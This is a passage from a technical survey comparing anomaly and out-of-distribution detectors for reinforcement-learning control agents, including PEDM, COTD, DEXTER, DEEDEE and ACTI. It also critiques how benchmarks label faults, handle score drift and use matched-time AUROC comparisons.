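Other detectors ignore the agent's estimates and compare its current state with recorded ones. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the recorded states:

$$D^2(s) = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

The covariance matters because state numbers vary together. Suppose a lander usually falls faster when it is higher, with a correlation of 0.8 between height and falling speed. If both are one standard deviation above average, $D^2$ is 1.1. If the lander is falling fast near the ground, with height one standard deviation below average and speed one above, $D^2$ is 10, even though each number is as close to its average as before.

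In *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang and colleagues group game screens by the chosen action and apply the Mahalanobis distance to the policy network's internal description of each screen. They also use a robust version, in which outliers in the recordings have less influence on the estimated average and covariance. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) computes the distance in a learned summary of a physical system's observations and uses it to decide whether the learned policy or a second controller should act.

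The Mahalanobis distance suits recordings that form a single oval cloud. If a lander may approach the pad from the left or the right, the recordings form two clouds, and the average lies in the empty space between them. A kernel density estimate avoids this by placing a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ recorded states $s_i$ and averaging the bumps:

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(s - s_i), \qquad \text{score}(s) = -\log \hat p(s).$$

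The score is high where few recorded states lie nearby. The engineer has to choose the width. A very small width makes almost every new state look unfamiliar, and a very large one makes the two clouds merge again.

Both methods treat a state as OOD if it is far from the recordings or in a sparse region. This causes false alarms in rare but normal phases, such as the short start-up movements that Haider and colleagues' density detectors scored as anomalous. It also causes misses when a fault leaves each observation looking normal. Suppose a fault delays a lander's observations by five steps. Each observation is still a real state from an ordinary descent, so its distance and density are the same as they would have been without the delay. But the policy now reacts to an old tilt and fires its side engine too late. The craft may begin to swing, and the detector can respond once the swings become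 unusual, but by then the delay has already affected the flight.

Comparing pairs of successive observations would not help at first, because a delayed pair is also genuine. The detector would need the action as well, because the latest change in tilt comes from an engine burn five steps ago and does not match the burn the policy has just ordered.

$D^2$ can also miss abnormal states when the state contains many numbers. If a robot's state has 20 independent numbers, a typical state lies about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ standard deviations from the average, because the deviations in each number add up. If all 20 sensors froze at their average readings, $D^2$ would be zero, the least suspicious score possible, even though no recorded state would be near that point.

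### Predicting the next state

In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced a detector that compares what happened with what a learned model of the dynamics predicted. They called it PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). Its definition of OOD is a severe change to the MDP that shifts the transition function. The method works as follows:

1. The trained policy runs for 50 episodes in the normal environment. The engineer uses 90 per cent of the data to train the model and keeps the rest for setting the threshold.
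2. Five networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of the data.
3. Each network outputs an average and a variance for every number in the next state.
4. In use, the detector draws 200 possible next states, which the paper calls particles, from each network's prediction. This gives 1,000 particles.
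5. After the agent has acted, the detector measures how far each particle is from the real next state and takes the smallest error as the anomaly score.
6. It raises an alarm if the score reaches the threshold, for example the highest score in the episodes kept aside.

For a state with $n$ numbers, and with $\hat s_{b,k,i}$ for the $i$-th number of particle $k$ from network $b$, the score is

$$h = \min_{b,k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\hat s_{b,k,i} - s_{t+1,i}\bigr)^2.$$

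The predicted variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the use of several networks is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. For each number, a network that predicts an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ learns by reducing

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second term makes errors costly if the predicted variance is small, while the first discourages the network from predicting a large variance everywhere.

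Suppose the networks predict a single number, a falling speed of 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but stronger gravity makes the real speed 2.05. The closest of the 1,000 particles will usually be near 2.03, leaving an error of about 0.02. Under normal gravity, some particle would usually lie within 0.0001 of the real speed. If gusty wind normally made the standard deviation 0.1, a speed of 2.05 would be an ordinary outcome, and the detector would usually not react.

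Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on five kinds of physical disturbance: heavier bodies, an outside force, scaled actions, offset actions and noisy actions. Minor disturbances changed the original values by 1 per cent, and severe ones by up to 100 per cent. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five kinds, first for minor disturbances and then for severe ones.

| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
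|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian fitted to states | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Nearest recorded states | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Nearest recorded transitions | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.55 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

PEDM did little better than guessing on minor disturbances. Haider and colleagues accept this because those disturbances reduced the policies' reward by at most about 1 per cent. On severe disturbances, PEDM had the highest AUROC in three tasks and tied for the highest in HalfCheetah with a search for the nearest recorded transition. Its clearest advantage was in Cartpole, where the policy corrected for the disturbance.

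Including the action seems to help detection in these results. Adding the action and next state to the nearest-neighbour search helped in Cartpole but made little difference in the other tasks. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 comparison of detectors, reports a small but consistent benefit from conditioning its own detector, ACTI, on the action. This raised AUROC by 0.010 and shortened the detection delay by 6 steps.

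Haider and colleagues also tried using the disagreement among the particles as the score, without comparing them with the real next state. The AUROC on severe disturbances then fell from 0.96 to 0.49 in Cartpole and from 0.89 to 0.48 in Reacher. They suggest that the networks often made similar mistakes and were confident in them. Another, simpler reason to expect poor results is that the disagreement depends only on the current state and action, so it has the same blind spot as UBOOD. Five networks that have all learned normal gravity will agree on the wrong next state when gravity changes.

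### Large errors and small ones

A large prediction error may only mean that the next state is hard to predict. For example, a lander might sometimes fly in calm air with small gusts and sometimes in gusts ten times as strong. Even with a perfect model, the real next states and the model's particles both spread out ten times as far in the strong gusts, so the typical squared error is one hundred times as large. If the engineer sets the threshold for calm air, the detector will raise false alarms in strong but familiar gusts, and if she sets it for strong gusts, the detector may miss faults in calm air.

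Haider and colleagues tried two scores that measure each error against the predicted spread, one based on the likelihood of the real next state and one on how extreme that state was under the prediction. In Cartpole, both were almost as good as the particles, but in HalfCheetah both had an AUROC of about 0.85, against 0.93 for the particles. Haider and colleagues attribute this gap to HalfCheetah's larger number of state variables. When a prediction covers many variables, the likelihood can be very low even for normal outcomes, so small errors in the model have a large effect.

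PEDM can also miss a fault that has only a small effect on each step. Haider and colleagues tested it on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults. It detected random noise almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 or 1.00 in all seven environments. Its AUROC for sensor drift, where readings gradually move away from the true values, was 0.57 in CartPole and 0.65 in HalfCheetah. Drift harmed the policy less than the other faults in most environments, but it still lowered the CartPole reward from 500 to 468.

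PEDM also raises no alarm in an unfamiliar state if its networks can still predict the next step. This is correct under Haider and colleagues' definition, but the policy may have no useful experience there.

### Rebuilding the next state

Prashant and colleagues wanted a detector that would notice both changed environments and unfamiliar states. Their method, COTD, uses conditional variational autoencoders. Each of these networks compresses the next state $s_2$ into a short random code and then rebuilds it, with the current state $s_1$ as additional information. The procedure has four steps:

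1. The trained policy runs in the normal environment, and five autoencoders train on the resulting pairs of states.
2. The policy runs for a further $M$ steps. The detector records all five rebuilding errors at each step and sorts the $5M$ errors.
3. The engineer picks a cut-off from this sorted list, from which Prashant and colleagues derive a claimed guarantee on the detection rate.
4. In use, the detector raises an alarm if none of the five errors for a new transition is below the cut-off.

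The last rule amounts to using the smallest error as the score:

$$c(s_1, s_2) = \min_{j=1,\dots,5}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert \hat s_2^{\,(j)} - s_2 \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s_2^{\,(j)}$ is the version of $s_2$ that autoencoder $j$ rebuilt.

PEDM predicts the next state without seeing it, whereas each of COTD's autoencoders receives the next state and reconstructs it. COTD can detect unfamiliar states because autoencoders tend to reconstruct common examples better than rare ones. The method therefore depends on imperfect reconstruction, since an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct any input accurately would also reconstruct abnormal ones.

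COTD does not receive the action as an input. With a fixed policy this is often harmless, because the current state largely determines the action. But if an engineer installs a new policy that fires a different engine in the same state, COTD may flag the result even though the physics has not changed. PEDM could still predict the result if its recordings include similar actions in similar states.

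Prashant and colleagues compared the detectors on 2,000 episodes in each task: 1,000 in the normal environment, 500 with random disturbances to the actions, and 500 with changed parameters. The table gives AUROC.

| Task | Rare states: COTD | Changed parameters: COTD / PEDM / DEXTER | Disturbed actions: COTD / PEDM / DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.66 / 0.73 |
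| Ant | 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.83 |
| Pendulum | 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.81 |
| CartPole | 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.73 / 0.78 |

COTD has the best average in each task, but DEXTER did better on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks, and UBOOD did slightly better on rare states in Pendulum, with 0.82. COTD's main strength is that it covers both kinds of OOD with one score, but an engineer cannot tell from that score what caused an alarm. The state may be rare, the physics may have changed, or the next state may be hard to predict, as with the door that opens half the time.

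Prashant and colleagues also report that training the autoencoders on states two steps apart made detection more accurate but slower. Some changes are too small to detect in one transition but are easier to detect over a longer stretch of the run.

### Patterns over ten steps

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER in 2024 for disturbances that are correlated over time. They define OOD broadly, as any sensory or semantic anomaly. DEXTER treats each number in the state as a separate time series:

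1. It cuts the recordings of normal runs into windows of ten steps.
2. For each state number in each window, it computes a long list of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. According to *DEEDEE*, there are 794 of them.
3. It fits one isolation forest to the statistics of each state number.
4. In use, it computes the same statistics for the latest ten steps, obtains a score from each forest and averages the scores.

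An isolation forest divides the data again and again at random points until each example is alone. Unusual examples tend to need fewer divisions. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of divisions needed to isolate an example $x$, and $c(n)$ is the number expected in a sample of $n$ examples, the standard score is

$$I(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}.$$

It is close to 1 for an example that the forest isolates quickly. For a state with $m$ numbers, DEXTER's score is the average $A_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} I_d(x_{t,d})$, where $x_{t,d}$ holds the statistics of the $d$-th number over the latest window.

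In the simplest test, the true state stayed constant and the agent observed only noise. At a random time, the noise changed from independent values to correlated ones:

$$Y_t = \varepsilon_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$, for example 0.95, sets the correlation. A second version linked each value to the one two steps earlier. Nasvytis and colleagues kept the overall strength of the noise the same, so the readings became smoother but not more extreme.

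PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 on these two versions, and DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83. PEDM fails because its prediction errors stay about as large when the noise becomes correlated. During normal runs, its networks learn that the current reading doesn't help predict the next, so they always predict the same average and spread. Correlated noise keeps that average and spread overall. Successive errors do become similar, but PEDM scores each step separately and cannot detect this.

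The table shows how the ranking changes with the disturbance.

| Disturbance | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, correlated over one step | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Pure noise, correlated over two steps | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Light sensor noise in Reacher, correlated over one step | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Strong sensor noise in Reacher, correlated over one step | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Minor action noise in Cartpole | 0.66 | 0.75 |
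| Severe action noise in Cartpole | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The Reacher results show that PEDM can detect some correlated noise, but its AUROC in Reacher fell back to about 0.5 when the correlation skipped a step. DEXTER was also unreliable when the correlated noise changed the Reacher arm's actual state instead of the readings, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70.

Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe disturbances to its need for a longer window. Just after a fault begins, the window still includes normal steps, but ten steps later every reading comes from the faulty period. Cartpole runs can last 200 steps, so this delay probably isn't the whole explanation. DEXTER also doesn't receive the agent's actions as input. If the policy keeps the pole balanced despite noisy motors, the motion may look ordinary, but PEDM can detect that the action did not move the cart as expected.

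In Cartpole, DEXTER also had a higher AUROC on the minor version of each of the five physical disturbances than on the severe version, although a stronger fault should normally be easier to detect. Each fault lasted until the end of the run, so faulty steps came later on average than normal ones. Some of DEXTER's apparent success on minor faults may therefore come from ordinary differences between early and late steps.

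Results for disturbed actions also conflict between papers. In Prashant and colleagues' CartPole tests, DEXTER scored 0.78 and PEDM 0.73, but Nasvytis and colleagues found that PEDM scored higher than DEXTER under severe action noise. Neither ranking can be treated as a general result about the detectors, because the tests differed. Prashant and colleagues trained a different kind of agent and ended each run at the first alarm, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues computed AUROC from the scores of individual steps.

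### Two statistics in place of 794

*DEEDEE* (2025) keeps DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but replaces the 794 statistics with two. For each state number, it computes the average over the window and a measure of how close the latest reading $x_w$ is to the earlier readings $x_1, \dots, x_{w-1}$:

$$k = s\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\Bigr).$$

The numbers $s$ and $\sigma$ adjust the scale and sensitivity. The similarity $k$ falls as the latest reading gets further from the others. As in DEXTER, a separate forest scores each number in the state, and the detector averages the scores.

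On data from 45 short runs, DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. On correlated noise, its average AUROC was about 5 points higher than DEXTER's when the noise affected the readings and about 9 points higher when it affected the actual state.

The paper presents DEEDEE's detection of correlated noise as puzzling, since neither of its statistics measures correlation. A short calculation explains much of this result. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of ten independent readings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, because high and low values tend to cancel. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring readings, they cancel much less, and the standard deviation of the average rises to about 0.92. The expected value of the sum in the formula for $k$ also falls, from 18 to about 4,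 because the latest reading is now close to its neighbours.

The same calculation suggests why noise correlated over two steps is somewhat harder to detect in this simple setting. Only every other reading is correlated, so the standard deviation of the average rises only to about 0.68, not 0.92.

DEEDEE's use of only two statistics also limits what it can detect. Shuffling the first nine readings in a window would leave both statistics unchanged, so DEEDEE would miss a fault that changed only their order, whereas some of DEXTER's statistics would change. Both detectors also treat each number in the state separately. If a faulty sensor made a lander's position stop changing in line with its velocity, but each series still looked normal by itself, neither detector could detect the fault. Even if one series looks unusual, averaging the scores can hide it. In a state with 17 numbers, a single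 faulty sensor directly affects only one of the 17 scores.

On severe physical disturbances in Reacher, DEEDEE had much the same weakness as DEXTER. It scored 0.65 on both action noise and an outside force, while PEDM scored 0.99 and 0.98. Some of the paper's other comparisons need caution. The text says that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, but in the paper's results PEDM scored higher in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. For physical disturbances, many scores are identical across different faults and strengths. The paper lists DEXTER's scores with a heavier Reacher arm as 0.85 and 0.88, the same as for Pusher, while Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.71 and 0.73. This may be a copying error.

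Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining DEXTER with PEDM, since DEXTER does better on correlated noise and PEDM on sudden, severe changes. An alarm that sounds when either detector reacts would catch more faults, but it would also raise the false alarms of both. If each flags 5 per cent of normal steps, the pair will flag between 5 and 10 per cent. The table lists what each family of detectors could contribute.

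| Family | Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's uncertainty: UBOOD, policy entropy | Spread of the reward estimates, or randomness of the chosen action | Unfamiliar states and actions, if the estimates are good | Changed physics in familiar states; new states where the agent is confident |
| Distance or density of states | How far the current state is from recorded states, or how rare it is | Extreme readings and unusual combinations of readings | Delayed observations; faults that the policy corrects |
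| Transition prediction: PEDM | Error in the predicted next state | Sudden, large changes in physics or in how actions take effect | Slow drift and much correlated noise; unfamiliar states with predictable steps |
| Transition reconstruction: COTD | Error in the rebuilt next state | Changed physics and rarely visited states | Changes too small to show in one step; abnormal states that the network copies well |
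| Patterns over time: DEXTER, DEEDEE | Statistics of each state number over ten steps | Correlated noise and shifts in the average reading | Many severe faults that the policy corrects; broken relations between state numbers |

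## How can a detector be tested when its labels are made by the experimenter?

The AUROCs in the last section depend on labels that the experimenters made themselves. They usually start a run normally, introduce a fault at a step they have chosen and leave it active until the run ends. They then label every earlier step ID and every later one OOD. If the fault begins at step $t^*$, the label at step $t$ is

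$$y_t = 0 \ \text{ if } t < t^*, \qquad y_t = 1 \ \text{ if } t \ge t^*.$$

Nasvytis and colleagues choose $t^*$, the step at which they switch the fault on, at random for each run, at least five steps from either end. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues always place it a third of the way through, at step 166 of 500. The experimenter therefore knows the true condition at every step, which nobody can know for a real lander. But the label records when the experimenter switched the fault on, and a detector can respond only once the fault has changed the data.

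### Faults that change nothing yet

An engine stuck repeating one burn makes no difference while the policy commands that same burn, and a fault that grows slowly starts close to zero. In both cases, the test labels steps as OOD even though they look normal, and it counts low anomaly scores on those steps as misses.

We can calculate how much this lowers the AUROC. Suppose that a share $f$ of the steps labelled OOD look exactly like normal ones, and that a detector separates all the others perfectly. If we pick an OOD step and an ID step at random, the detector ranks them correctly with probability $1-f$ and otherwise has to guess, so the highest AUROC it can reach is

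$$(1-f)\times 1 + f \times \tfrac12 = 1 - \tfrac{f}{2}.$$

If three in ten of the OOD steps look normal, even a perfect detector scores only 0.85.

Whole runs can have the same problem. For their altered LunarLander runs, Prashant and colleagues drew gravity from a range that includes the training value, and the ranges for their other tasks also include the training values. In Ant, if they drew motor strength uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, about one altered run in ten had motors within 5 per cent of normal strength but still counted as OOD. If those runs were indistinguishable from normal ones, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.95. Their detector, COTD, scored 0.86 on this test, so the labels can explain only part of its errors. The share of near-normal runs also differs between tasks. In Pendulum, gravity ranged from 0.1 to 50, so only about 2 per cent of uniform draws would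 fall within 5 per cent of the training value of 10.

Prashant and colleagues used their 1,000 unaltered runs both to test for rarely visited states and to count false alarms. An alarm during an unusually fast descent under normal gravity could therefore count as correct in the first test and as a false alarm in the second.

### The strength of a fault and the direction of a score

Nasvytis and colleagues graded noise by how much it lowered the reward. In Acrobot, noise in the states tended to raise the reward, so they left that setting out. The omission removes a case in which the dynamics differ but no drop in reward would reveal the change, though it does not obviously favour any detector.

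Another problem is that the grades reflect how much the uncorrelated noise present from the start reduced the agent's performance, whereas the fault was the later switch to correlated noise of the same strength. "Strong" therefore describes how noisy the run was both before and after the switch, and the switch itself might have reduced performance a lot or only a little.

They also report the larger of AUROC and $1 - \text{AUROC}$, reasoning that unusually low scores can be as suspicious as unusually high ones. If a detector's scores fell after the fault and gave an AUROC of 0.3, the paper would list 0.7. An engineer could use such a detector if she knew in advance which way its scores would move, but this method uses the test labels to choose the direction afterwards. DEXTER+C, the alarm rule that Nasvytis and colleagues add to DEXTER, keeps a running total that rises only when scores are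 above average, so it would not react to a fault that lowered them, even if the reported AUROC were high.

With this rule, no detector can score below 0.5, and a detector that guesses will usually score above 0.5 by chance. If the AUROC of a guessing detector varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reported figure would average 0.54. This hardly affects DEXTER's best results, which are above 0.9, but it matters more for the many scores in the comparison that lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The inflation applies to every detector tested, so it does not favour DEXTER.

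### Editing a recording or disturbing a live run

*OOD-RL-Bench*, which appeared in July 2026, is a framework for making such tests comparable. Its demonstration uses eight detectors, nine faults and the single LunarLander policy described earlier. Mittag and colleagues tested each detector on twenty runs per fault. Six of the detectors are versions of methods from the previous section:

- PEDM, which predicts the next state;
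- the Mahalanobis distance;
- a kernel density estimate;
- an autoencoder;
- the disagreement among several prediction models;
- statistics over a moving window.

The other two are CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up deviations from a reference value, and a Lyapunov-divergence detector, which measures how quickly a run separates from the most similar recorded run.

Mittag and colleagues introduced five of the faults by editing finished recordings and four by disturbing the simulator during a run.

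| Fault | What changes from step 166 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random noise on all eight state numbers | edited |
| Sensor dropout | Individual readings randomly become zero | edited |
| Correlation break | The values of some state numbers swap places in time | edited |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | edited |
| Observation delay | An earlier state, up to ten steps old, replaces each state | edited |
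| Stuck engine | An engine action repeats in place of the commanded one | live |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state grows by a constant factor | live |
| Gradual drift | The same factor builds up over 200 steps | live |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | The factor applies only when the policy commands the main engine | live |

Editing keeps everything except the fault identical, but it does not work for a stuck engine, which changes the flight itself. For this fault, Mittag and colleagues record the action the policy commanded and keep the action the engine carried out in a separate field, which the detectors do not use. This imitates a machine whose ordinary logs do not reveal the fault. PEDM therefore predicts the result of an action the engine may not have performed, and it can detect the fault only from the difference between its prediction and the lander's actual motion.

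Mittag and colleagues consider editing a recording faithful when the fault only corrupts the recorded observations. This assumption is questionable for most sensor faults, because a policy that received noisy readings would react to them. In the edited recordings, the lander continues a normal flight while its readings jump about or turn to zero. The test therefore represents a fault in the data link to the detector better than a fault in a sensor that the policy relies on. The delay test has the same limitation, since the edited recording lacks any swinging that delayed readings might cause in a live flight. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid this problem by adding sensor noise before the policy chooses its action.

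### Scores that rise in a normal run

Anomaly scores can change during a run even when nothing is wrong. For example, a lander's movements may be harder to predict near the ground, so a detector's prediction error may rise as the lander descends. Because the fault always comes in the later part of the run, this drift can look like detection when a test compares steps before and after the fault begins.

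The example below shows a fault-free run of six steps and two versions of it with a fault from step 4 onward. One fault does not change the scores, and the other raises each score by 1.5.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fault without effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fault with effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

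Comparing the last three scores of each faulty run with its first three gives an AUROC of 1 for both faults, even though one fault had no effect. A detector that only counted steps would also get an AUROC of 1.

Choosing a random onset only partly removes the step counter's advantage. If all runs are equally long, the onset is equally likely at any point, and we pool the scores of many runs, the step counter still has an AUROC of about 0.83. For comparison, DEXTER's highest score on the physical disturbances in Cartpole and Reacher, which also began at random times, was 0.76.

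Mittag and colleagues solve the problem with a matched-time comparison. They pair each faulty run with a fault-free twin that starts from the same random seed, and compare only the scores from the fault's onset onwards. In the example, the harmless fault and its twin both score 4, 5 and 6 over those steps. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be. The fault with an effect scores 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, which are higher than the twin's scores in eight of nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. It is below 1 because the calculation pools the three steps, so the faulty run's 5.5 at step 4 is also compared with the twin's 6 at step 6.

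They also measured the drift directly by scoring fault-free runs and pretending that a fault began at step 166. Without drift, the AUROC of this null test should be about 0.5. It was 0.81 for the Lyapunov detector, between 0.64 and 0.68 for five others, including PEDM, and 0.38 for the density detector. The density detector's scores therefore tended to fall during normal runs, so an ordinary comparison would make it look worse than it is.

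Averaged over the nine faults, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 in the ordinary comparison to 0.539 in the matched one. Most of its apparent success came from the difference between early and late steps. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874, and it ranked first in the matched comparison. Mittag and colleagues also report the ordinary AUROC minus the null AUROC plus 0.5 as a check, but this can overcorrect. In the six-step example, it would give 0.5 for both faults, missing the one that had an effect.

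The twin is a good control for edited faults because the two recordings are identical except for the edit. With a live fault, the two runs can diverge. Suppose a stuck engine keeps the lander in the air after its twin has landed. A detector that scores flight higher than rest would then appear to detect the fault, although it would give the same score to an ordinary slow descent. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such later consequences because the fault caused them. A high matched-time score for a live fault therefore does not show what the detector responded to.

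### Easy faults and hard ones

The table gives the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault and the detector that reached it.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Correlation break | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | Density | 0.997 |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Stuck engine | Density | 0.919 |
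| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 |

The four easiest faults are all edits that make a recording look physically odd. For example, a lander's height becomes zero for one step and returns to normal at the next, which is easy to detect. These faults can reveal that a detector does not work at all, but they do little to distinguish between good detectors.

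Some of the live faults were also large. In a separate test, Mittag and colleagues varied the severity of the scaled dynamics. PEDM reached its AUROC of 0.927 at a severity of 0.8, where every change of state is 2.2 times its normal size. When the changes were only 15 per cent larger than normal, its AUROC was 0.608. A score for "changed dynamics" therefore means little without the size of the change.

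The delay is hard to detect because each delayed reading is a real state from an ordinary descent. PEDM has the advantage of using the action, but its AUROC of 0.697 is still modest.

For action-conditioned dynamics, the labels may be as much to blame as the detectors. The fault directly changes only the steps on which the policy commands the main engine, but every later step counts as OOD. If the policy used the main engine on 27 per cent of these steps, a detector that recognised every altered transition and found nothing odd about the others could score no more than

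$$1 - \tfrac{0.73}{2} \approx 0.635,$$

almost exactly PEDM's result. The benchmark paper does not give the true share, and the fault may also push the lander into unusual states between burns, so this is only a possible explanation. It would be easy to check by labelling the altered steps separately.

Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding from the stuck-engine result that a density detector can diagnose an engine fault. The detector did well because the stuck engine soon took the lander into states that were rare in the recordings, and anything else that took it there would have raised the same alarm.

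The averages over all nine faults show how much the ranking depends on the measure. The third column is the share of matched fault-free steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the OOD steps. A detector no better than chance would flag about 95 per cent of them.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
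| Window statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked the steps best, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data.

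Doubtful labels distort the third column most. Suppose that 10 per cent of the steps labelled OOD look normal and the rest are obvious. To detect 95 per cent of the OOD steps, the detector has to flag half of the normal-looking ones, and therefore also half of the truly normal steps. Its AUROC would still be 0.95. There was a similar gap with the stuck engine, where the density detector had an AUROC of 0.919 but flagged 51 per cent of normal steps at the same detection rate. Part of the reason may be that on some steps the stuck engine happened to do what the policy wanted.

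These results come from one environment and one policy. Agents trained for the same task can behave very differently, so the ranking might change with another lander policy. Twenty runs of the same policy cannot show whether it would.

### Choosing severities before seeing the scores

Mittag and the same two colleagues addressed several of these limits in their later paper on transition irreversibility. They compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and used all of them, regardless of performance. They counted each policy as one observation in the statistical analysis, because runs of the same policy share its patterns of behaviour and the detectors fitted to it.

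Their procedure also prevents researchers from picking the fault strengths at which a favoured detector looks best. They chose the strengths before running any detector, in three steps:

1. They ran a pilot policy from twenty starting seeds with each fault at a range of severities, and measured the effect on the run.
2. They fitted a curve to these effects that could rise or stay level with severity but never fall.
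3. From the curve, they picked five levels, at about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest effect that the fault could have in that environment.

Of the 54 combinations of nine faults and six environments, fifteen were rejected. In some, a higher severity had a smaller effect. Others did not offer five distinct levels of effect, or made the simulator numerically unstable. Action-conditioned faults were also rejected if the triggering action made up less than 20 per cent or more than 80 per cent of normal steps for any of five policies. LunarLander failed this test, which fits the suspicion that its earlier AUROC of 0.636 partly reflected how often the main engine fired.

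Only four faults qualified in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator, of which the stuck engine is an example. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require six faults, but lowered the number to four after seeing which ones qualified. They had not yet tested any detectors, so the change could not have favoured a particular method.

The selection is fair to the detectors, but it changes what the average score measures. The main average excludes observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, the two hardest faults in the earlier benchmark, which each failed in four of the six environments. Three of the four remaining faults are edits to recordings. The best detectors scored above 0.99 on all three in the earlier benchmark, though the new study also includes much weaker versions of them.

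### ACTI and the source of its advantage

The paper's own detector is ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility). Mittag and colleagues designed it for transitions that are hard to predict even in a normal run. A forward model $q_f$ estimates how probable the next state is, given the current state and action. A reverse model $q_r$ estimates how probable the current state is, given the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference of their logarithms:

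$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

The score is meant to cancel out the difficulty of predicting a transition when it is equally hard to predict in both directions. Mittag and colleagues took inspiration from physics, where researchers compare a process with its time reversal, but they do not claim that the score measures a physical quantity.

ACTI then compares $i_t$ with the average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ that it had at the same step of normal runs:

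$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

The final anomaly score is the average of the latest twenty values of $z_t$. Calibrating by time step removes ordinary score drift if new runs go through the same phases at about the same times as the old ones.

On the four shared faults, ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, followed by two of its own variants. The best detector outside this family was PEDM, with 0.917. ACTI's lead was largest on the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780. ACTI was also faster to compute, at 1.7 microseconds per transition compared with 222 for PEDM.

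Mittag and colleagues then tested which parts of the method were responsible. ACTI-Forward leaves out the reverse model but keeps the same calibration and averaging. STI keeps both models but does not give them the action. The table lists how each change affected AUROC and detection delay. The calibration and averaging results come from the middle severity level, and the others from all five.

| Change | AUROC | Detection delay |
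|---|---|---|
| Adding the reverse model (ACTI against ACTI-Forward) | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps longer |
| Adding the action (ACTI against STI) | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
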